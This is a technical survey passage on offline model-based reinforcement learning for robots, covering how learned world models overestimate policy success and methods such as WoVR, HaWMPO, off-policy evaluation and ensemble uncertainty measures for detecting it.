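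The harm this does depends on which failures the model predicts as successes. Suppose a careful grasp works 60% of the time and a hasty one 20%. If the model mispredicts half of each grasp's failures, the predicted success rates become 80% and 60%, and training still favours the careful grasp, though by a smaller margin. If it mispredicts nearly all failed hasty grasps but no failed careful ones, the hasty grasp looks almost perfect and the policy learns to use it, which is a case of model exploitation.

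### WoVR: shorter rollouts and a refreshed model

In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe this problem and address it in three ways. They always give the world model the first image of the episode along with the most recent ones, which keeps the scene stable over long rollouts. They start some rollouts from recorded images shortly before the point where the policy usually fails, so that fewer errors accumulate before that point. They also update the world model once during training, using new recordings of the improved policy.

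The reward comes from a classifier that checks generated images for success, and the steps after the first apparent success do not count. Longer rollouts therefore offer more chances for a false success.

Jiang and colleagues started from a policy trained to imitate one demonstration per LIBERO task. Each method could use 2,500 trajectories per task group from the benchmark's simulator, which stood in for the real world. The average success rate over four groups was 40.5% for the starting policy and 69.5% after training with WoVR. WMPO, an earlier method that trains inside a fixed world model, reached 50.9%, and GRPO without a world model reached 44.6%. On a real Franka arm, WoVR raised the average success rate over three tasks from 51.1% to 80.0%, and on a less precise arm from 15.5% to 28.9%.

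Tests on two task groups show how much the new recordings contributed.

| World model and rollouts | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Starting policy, no training in the model | 50.0% |
| 1,500 trajectories from the starting policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 trajectories from the starting policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 from the starting policy and 1,000 from the improved one, without starts near failures | 79.7% |
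| The same, with starts near failures | 82.5% |

A thousand more trajectories from the starting policy added 1.7 points, compared with 6.7 points when the extra thousand came from the improved policy. Before the refresh with the improved policy's data, success in the model could keep rising while success in the benchmark lagged. The two were closer afterwards.

A lack of recorded failures does not fully explain this. The starting policy failed in about half of its attempts on these two groups, so its trajectories must have contained many failures. But these were the starting policy's failures, and as the new policy's behaviour changed, it met situations that the recordings did not cover.

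### HaWMPO: smaller rewards for unreliable video

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, keep the world model fixed and reduce the reward wherever its video looks unreliable. They generate videos for recorded actions, compare them with what really happened and train a network to predict the size of the discrepancy. During policy training there is no real video for comparison, so the network estimates a score $H$ between 0 and 1 from the generated video and the actions. The reward $R$ becomes

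$$\hat R=(1-\alpha H)\,R .$$

The score separated unreliable videos from reliable ones with an AUROC of 0.94 when checked against human labels on 50 short videos. Image quality alone had an AUROC of 0.31, worse than chance, so sharp-looking video was no sign of a correct prediction.

HaWMPO raised the average success rate on three LIBERO groups from 48.7% to 63.7%. In the researchers' own run, WoVR without its refresh reached 60.9%. HaWMPO was 8 points better than WoVR on Spatial and 2.6 points better on Object, but 2.4 points worse on Goal. These results use $\alpha=0.3$. Setting $\alpha=1$ raised Goal success from 61.6% to 66.2%, so the best setting differs between tasks, and finding it requires test runs outside the model. On a real robot, HaWMPO averaged 80.0% over two tasks, compared with 72.5% for WoVR and 67.5% for the starting policy. Each method had 40 trials, so HaWMPO succeeded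 in three more trials than WoVR.

The formula also fails to penalize a false success that is the only success in its group, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation when it computes advantages. Suppose one of eight rollouts shows a false success and the score detects it perfectly, so $H=1$. With $\alpha=0.3$, its reward falls from 1 to 0.7, but its advantage stays at 2.47. If the group also contains a genuine success with $H=0$, the advantage of the false success falls from 1.62 to 1.21 and that of the genuine one rises to 1.96. The method is therefore weakest on hard tasks, where genuine successes are rare.

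### Which repairs need new data

Some of these repairs use only existing recordings, while others require someone to run new actions and so leave the fixed-dataset setting.

| Repair | What it adds | New robot or simulator runs |
|---|---|---|
| CureWM | Altered demonstrations with their real outcomes | Yes |
| ProWorld's failure training | Missed grasps from a simulator | Yes |
| WoVR's refresh | 1,000 trajectories per task group from the improved policy | Yes |
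| WoVR's starts near failures | Nothing | No |
| DreamTrue's defect training | Human labels for generated videos | No |
| HaWMPO's reward reduction | A reliability score learned from existing recordings | No |

A simulator that can execute altered actions for CureWM could also train the policy directly, so the method makes most sense where its corrections carry over to situations that nobody can simulate. ProWorld provides some evidence that this kind of transfer is possible, because failures from a simulator improved its predictions for a real robot.

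The fixes that don't require new runs are more limited. Starting rollouts near failures requires recordings of attempts that nearly failed, which a set of clean demonstrations may not include. HaWMPO's score is learned from recorded actions, including failed ones, and may itself be wrong about actions unlike them. DreamTrue's labels add general knowledge about how objects behave, but not measurements of how firmly a particular gripper holds a particular cup.

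A simpler option is to train more often on the failures already in the dataset. *World Models Dream of Success* tested this by repeating the 300 failures in the official LIBERO recordings to add 822 training records, as many as CureWM added. Optimism fell only from 79.5% to 78.3%.

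## How overestimation is tested for before deployment

A policy trained on a fixed dataset comes with a predicted return, but the dataset contains no runs of that policy to check the prediction against. Developers can set aside part of the recordings and measure how well the world model predicts them. These held-out recordings come from the same behaviour policy as the training data, so they test the model mainly where it had plenty of data. For example, if the model's error is 1 in a rare situation that makes up one in 10,000 recorded steps, and 0.01 everywhere else, the average error on the held-out recordings is about 0.0101. For a new policy that spends a tenth of its time in that situation, the average error is 0.109.

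Held-out error is more informative when the recordings are varied. In *Models, Pixels, and Rewards*, Babaeizadeh, Saffar and colleagues (2020) compared five world model designs on seven simulated control tasks with camera images. When each model gathered its own data, there was no clear relation between accuracy and score. When all five trained on the same 1.25 million samples per task, the models that fitted the data better usually scored higher. This dataset pooled the trajectories of every design from the first experiment, so it covered far more behaviour than recordings of a single cautious driver would.

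### Comparing predicted and achieved returns

Researchers with a simulator or a robot can measure overoptimism directly by running the policy both in the model and outside it. Robot researchers usually compare success rates. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared them for six policies in 90 matched sessions each and found a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88, based on 20 real and 50 simulated runs per policy. With 20 runs, the measured success rate of a policy that succeeds half the time has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so small overestimates are hard to detect.

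As with ProWorld, a high correlation doesn't rule out overoptimism. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that its model and the baseline both made tasks look easier than they were, although its model tracked the differences between policies more closely. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) reports that its model preserved the ranking of policies but had trouble with realistic object interaction. Even so, *GigaWorld-1* (2026) uses the correlation as its main measure of how well a world model evaluates policies.

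The average error can be near zero even when individual predictions are off by much more. Li and colleagues report that predicted success rates in the DreamTrue tests were only 0.42 percentage points too high on average, but the typical error was 7.1 points. A developer who picks the policy with the highest predicted success rate will tend to pick one whose rate was overestimated.

A test's result also depends on which policies it uses. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* used six from a public leaderboard, none of which had been trained to score well in its world model. A policy trained inside the model has had many chances to learn to exploit the model's errors, so the model may predict that policy's success much less accurately.

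### Off-policy evaluation

Without a simulator, developers can try to estimate a policy's return from recordings of other policies, which is called *off-policy evaluation*. One approach, *importance sampling*, gives more weight to recorded trajectories that the new policy would be more likely to produce. For $N$ trajectories with returns $R_i$, the estimate is

$$\hat J_{\text{IS}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\left(\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}{\pi_b(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}\right)R_i .$$

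Importance sampling needs no world model because the environment's transition probabilities are the same for both policies and cancel out. It also corrects for luck. In the five-state example, returns of 10 and −10 appear equally often in the recordings for action 1, so importance sampling gives the correct value of 0.

The drawback of importance sampling is high variance. If the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at each step and the new policy's choice is always fixed, only about one recorded trajectory in a million matches the new policy for 20 steps. That trajectory gets a weight of about a million, and all the others get zero. If the dataset contains no match, the estimate is zero regardless of how good the policy is.

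*Direct methods* reduce the variance by fitting a model, at the price of possible bias. One option is to run the policy in a learned world model. If this is the same model that trained the policy, the estimate repeats the errors that the policy learned to exploit. Another is *fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE), which learns the policy's Q-values by repeatedly fitting $Q(s,a)$ to

$$r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\left[Q(s',a')\right]$$

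over the recorded transitions. Lucky and unlucky outcomes average out here too, but the policy may choose an action $a'$ that nobody recorded in state $s'$, and the network then has to guess its value.

*Doubly robust* methods start from a direct estimate and use importance weights to correct it:

$$\hat J_{\text{DR}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\left[\hat V(s_0^i)+\sum_t\gamma^t\rho_{0:t}^i\left(r_t^i-\hat Q(s_t^i,a_t^i)+\gamma\hat V(s_{t+1}^i)\right)\right],$$

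where $\rho_{0:t}^i$ is the product of the probability ratios up to step $t$. Take the five-state example again, and suppose a direct method wrongly values action 1 at 10. A quarter of the recorded trajectories take action 1 and get −10, which is 20 less than predicted. They have a weight of 2, so the average correction is $-\tfrac14\times2\times20=-10$, and the estimate becomes 0. When the weights are right, the result is unbiased even if the direct estimate is poor, and a good direct estimate lowers the variance. Over long horizons the weights can still become extreme.

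*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) tested such estimators on mixtures of a newly trained policy and the behaviour policy. Mixing in more of the behaviour policy generally made evaluation easier but the resulting policy more conservative. The policies expected to improve most on the behaviour policy therefore tend to be the hardest to evaluate. The experiments trained the new policy on one dataset and evaluated it on another so that chance errors in the first could not inflate the estimate.

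*Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) compared 33 methods across eight environments and found that none was consistently the best. Every kind of method did worse with long horizons and with large differences between the policy being evaluated and the one that collected the data. They all also needed more data when the environment was random, although direct methods handled randomness best.

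*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) reports that data coverage made a large difference. The correlation between estimated and true policy rankings was 0.69 on tasks with broad data and policies trained on those same data, but 0.25 on D4RL, where data and policies came from different sources. No method was close to perfect in either setting. On some tasks, FQE severely overestimated the value of poor policies, an especially harmful error when estimates are used to choose which policy to deploy.

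All these methods also fail if the recorded actions depended on something missing from the records. In the example of drivers who overtook only when the oncoming lane was clear, importance sampling gives the same overestimate as the world model, 75 instead of 45 for a policy of always overtaking.

### How well ensemble disagreement tracks error

Disagreement among the models in an ensemble can be computed for any predicted step without real runs. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested whether this disagreement is high where the model is wrong. In one test, models trained on one D4RL dataset predicted transitions from other datasets for the same robot. In the other, which was closer to actual use, the researchers trained policies in the model without a penalty and kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They then replayed each step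 of these policies' rollouts in the simulator, starting from the same state and action, to measure the model's true error.

The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the true error. The correlation would be 1 if the measure ranked all predictions correctly by error.

| Measure | Other datasets, running robot | Other datasets, hopping robot | Exploited model, running robot | Exploited model, hopping robot |
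|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest standard deviation any network predicts (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Largest difference between two networks (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of the whole ensemble | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Variance of the networks' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one network from the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

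The first three measures were useful but imperfect. For the running robot, they did clearly worse on the exploited rollouts, which are the cases a penalty has to catch. One likely reason is that training a policy without a penalty favors high predictions whether or not the networks agree on them, and some of those predictions will be errors that the networks share.

The good uncertainty measures tracked the model's error more closely than they tracked distance from the data. They could be low far from the data, which is correct if the model generalises well there. A rank correlation doesn't show whether a measure has the right scale, which matters when the measure is subtracted from the reward as a penalty. Measures based on the largest value in the ensemble tend to grow as networks are added, so a penalty tuned for five networks may be too strong for twenty. The standard deviation of the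 whole ensemble was much more stable.

The whole ensemble's standard deviation also includes the randomness that each network predicts. These correlations come from deterministic robots, so the measure, like MOPO's penalty, may work less well in a random environment.

### Predicting errors in video world models

Large video models are expensive to train, so an ensemble of them is often impractical. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, looked for warning signs within a single model. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on recordings of 200 simulated tasks. It compresses each image into a code, predicts the next code by removing noise in several steps, and turns the result back into an image. They proposed three measures:

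- **Round-trip error:** turn the predicted code into an image, compress that image again and measure how much the code has changed. A large change suggests an image unlike those in training.
- **Instability:** measure how much the prediction shifts between the later noise-removal steps.
- **Variation between samples:** repeat the prediction from different starting noise and measure the spread.

All three measures are higher when there is a lot of motion in the scene, so Hansen and Wang divide them by the amount of motion. On 9,000 held-out sequences, each measure had a rank correlation of about 0.8 in absolute value with the quality of the rollouts. The measures also predicted on which tasks the model largely ignored the actions, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. For tasks on which the rollout was worse than repeating the last image, the AUROC was 0.92 to 0.94. The amount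 of motion alone had an AUROC of 0.93 for these tasks, so the new measures added little for that kind of failure.

These results concern errors in images. A large error may not affect the return, but a small one, such as a slightly loose grip, can decide whether a task succeeds. Hansen and Wang describe variation between samples as epistemic uncertainty, but it also includes real randomness. If the car ahead brakes half the time, even a perfect model will produce different futures from different starting noise.

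They attribute the errors mainly to gaps in the data and tried two remedies. The first, *coverage-aware training*, samples each task, rather than each image, equally often. The 20 tasks with the most images had supplied 26% of the training images, and the 20 with the fewest had supplied 0.7%. Equal sampling lowered all three measures and improved the rollouts. It requires no new recordings, but it cannot supply situations missing from the existing ones.

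The second remedy is to collect new data. The researchers recorded 50 trajectories in live simulators for each of ten tasks the model had never seen, then continued training. One version, based on curiosity, generated candidate rollouts in the model and executed the one with the highest round-trip error. The table compares it with other ways of collecting the same number of trajectories. Image quality is measured relative to repeating the last image. The task score runs from 0 to 1, and acting at random scored 0.118.

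| Additional data | Image quality of rollouts (decibels) | Task score when planning |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| Robot takes no action | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.362 |

Data from curiosity came within about 10% of the expert and human data. Data from random actions greatly improved the predicted images, but the planner scored lower than it did with no new data, which suggests that prediction error is an unreliable guide to planning performance. Each score averages only three episodes per task, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The model was modest in size and all the tasks were simulated, so it is still unknown whether the measures work for much larger models or on real robots.

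### What deterministic benchmarks hide

Tests on D4RL's deterministic robots cannot show whether a planner assumes lucky outcomes or correctly averages over all of them, because each plan has only one possible outcome. The same is true of the Atari driving game Enduro, whose transitions and rewards Voloshin and colleagues list as deterministic.

A simple test can distinguish planners that average over outcomes from planners that search for the luckiest trajectory. One action always gives a reward of 6, and another gives 10 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. A planner that averages should switch from the second action to the first when $p$ falls below 0.6. A worst-case planner switches as soon as $p$ drops below 1. A planner that searches for the luckiest trajectory never switches, so at $p=0.3$ it predicts a reward of 10 but receives 3 on average. The switching point therefore shows what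 a method maximises. A benchmark fixed at $p=1$ cannot show this, because all three planners take the second action there.

Varying the amount of data separates luck from estimation error, because more data reduces only the estimation error. A fuller test would also vary how rare the bad outcomes are, how long the task lasts and how much the behaviour policy relied on information missing from the records. Voloshin and colleagues built environments that allow some of this. In one, they could change the task length and make the transitions or rewards random, and a related version hides part of the state.

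Existing tests cover parts of this range. Examples include ESPER's gambling task, the noisy D4RL and tokamak tasks used for ROMBRL, and *MiraBench*'s actions that are meant to fail. It would help to report each method's predicted return alongside its score, since the score alone doesn't show whether the method was overoptimistic.

### Tuning in the real environment

Researchers often tune offline methods by running trained policies in the real environment, as Ni and colleagues did for NEUBAY. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a different problem from training one policy offline and deploying it directly. It found that many papers select among policies this way without stating how many test runs they used. Some also use different settings for each task, which in effect makes each a different method.

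Their protocol makes the number of test runs explicit. Each method has one fixed range of settings for all tasks. The researchers train 20 policies with settings drawn from that range, then repeatedly pick eight at random and simulate a search for the best. Each trial in the search runs one policy for a single episode and gives its return. After each trial, the researchers record the true average return of the policy that currently looks best.

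Under this protocol, none of the ten methods did well on all nine datasets. The most consistent were two model-free methods, IQL and ReBRAC, the latter of which combines value learning with imitation. ReBRAC was the best method for at least one number of test runs on five datasets, and IQL on four. On tasks other than running and hopping, the three methods with world models (MOPO, MOReL and COMBO) never ranked above sixth or beat plain imitation.

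World models may still be useful on those tasks despite this ranking. The ranges of settings came from the original papers, which had tested the three methods only on simulated running and hopping robots. When Jackson and colleagues combined MOPO's world model with ReBRAC's policy training, the result beat the other model-based methods on six datasets and tied with MOPO on three, so part of the weakness came from the policy training. However, all the model-based methods received the environment's exact rule for when an episode ends, which a developer with only a dataset may not have.

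More test runs sometimes made the selection worse at first. On one hopping-robot dataset, some policies had a mediocre average return but occasionally scored higher than the best policies ever did. Jackson and colleagues call these *distractor policies*. As the search tried each policy once, it became more likely that a distractor would have a lucky episode and take the lead. The optimizer's curse applies even though every test run is real. If returns are normally distributed, the best single-episode score among eight equally good policies is on average 1.42 standard deviations above their true mean. Running the leading candidates repeatedly reduces this error.

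*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault and colleagues, 2025) presents TOReL, a method intended to avoid test runs. It chooses the settings of existing algorithms by the return that an ensemble of world models predicts. Predicted and true returns were strongly correlated, with statistical significance, in 18 of 28 tuning tasks, and the evidence was weaker in the other ten. On two robot datasets, a search in the real environment needed 16,000 and 36,000 additional steps to match TOReL's choice. Choosing the highest prediction can still favour a setting that produces overestimates.

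SOReL predicts the return itself by training a policy across an ensemble of models and taking the median return over its rollouts. Its average error was 120 for a running robot and 70 for a hopping robot, compared with 470 and 550 for FQE. The running-robot figure covers only the dataset sizes at which SOReL's uncertainty passed its own calibration check. This check compares the model's average squared error with the disagreement in the ensemble. It measures the error on the offline data, so it can miss errors that only the new policy encounters. SOReL tended to underestimate the return when data were scarce. The researchers collected broad datasets for these experiments and acknowledge that the estimates are biased when coverage is poor.

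Using the median also makes SOReL less sensitive to rare disasters. If the leading car brakes one time in ten, driving at full speed has a median return of 100 metres but an average of 87. Even with a perfect model, SOReL would overestimate the average by 13 metres.
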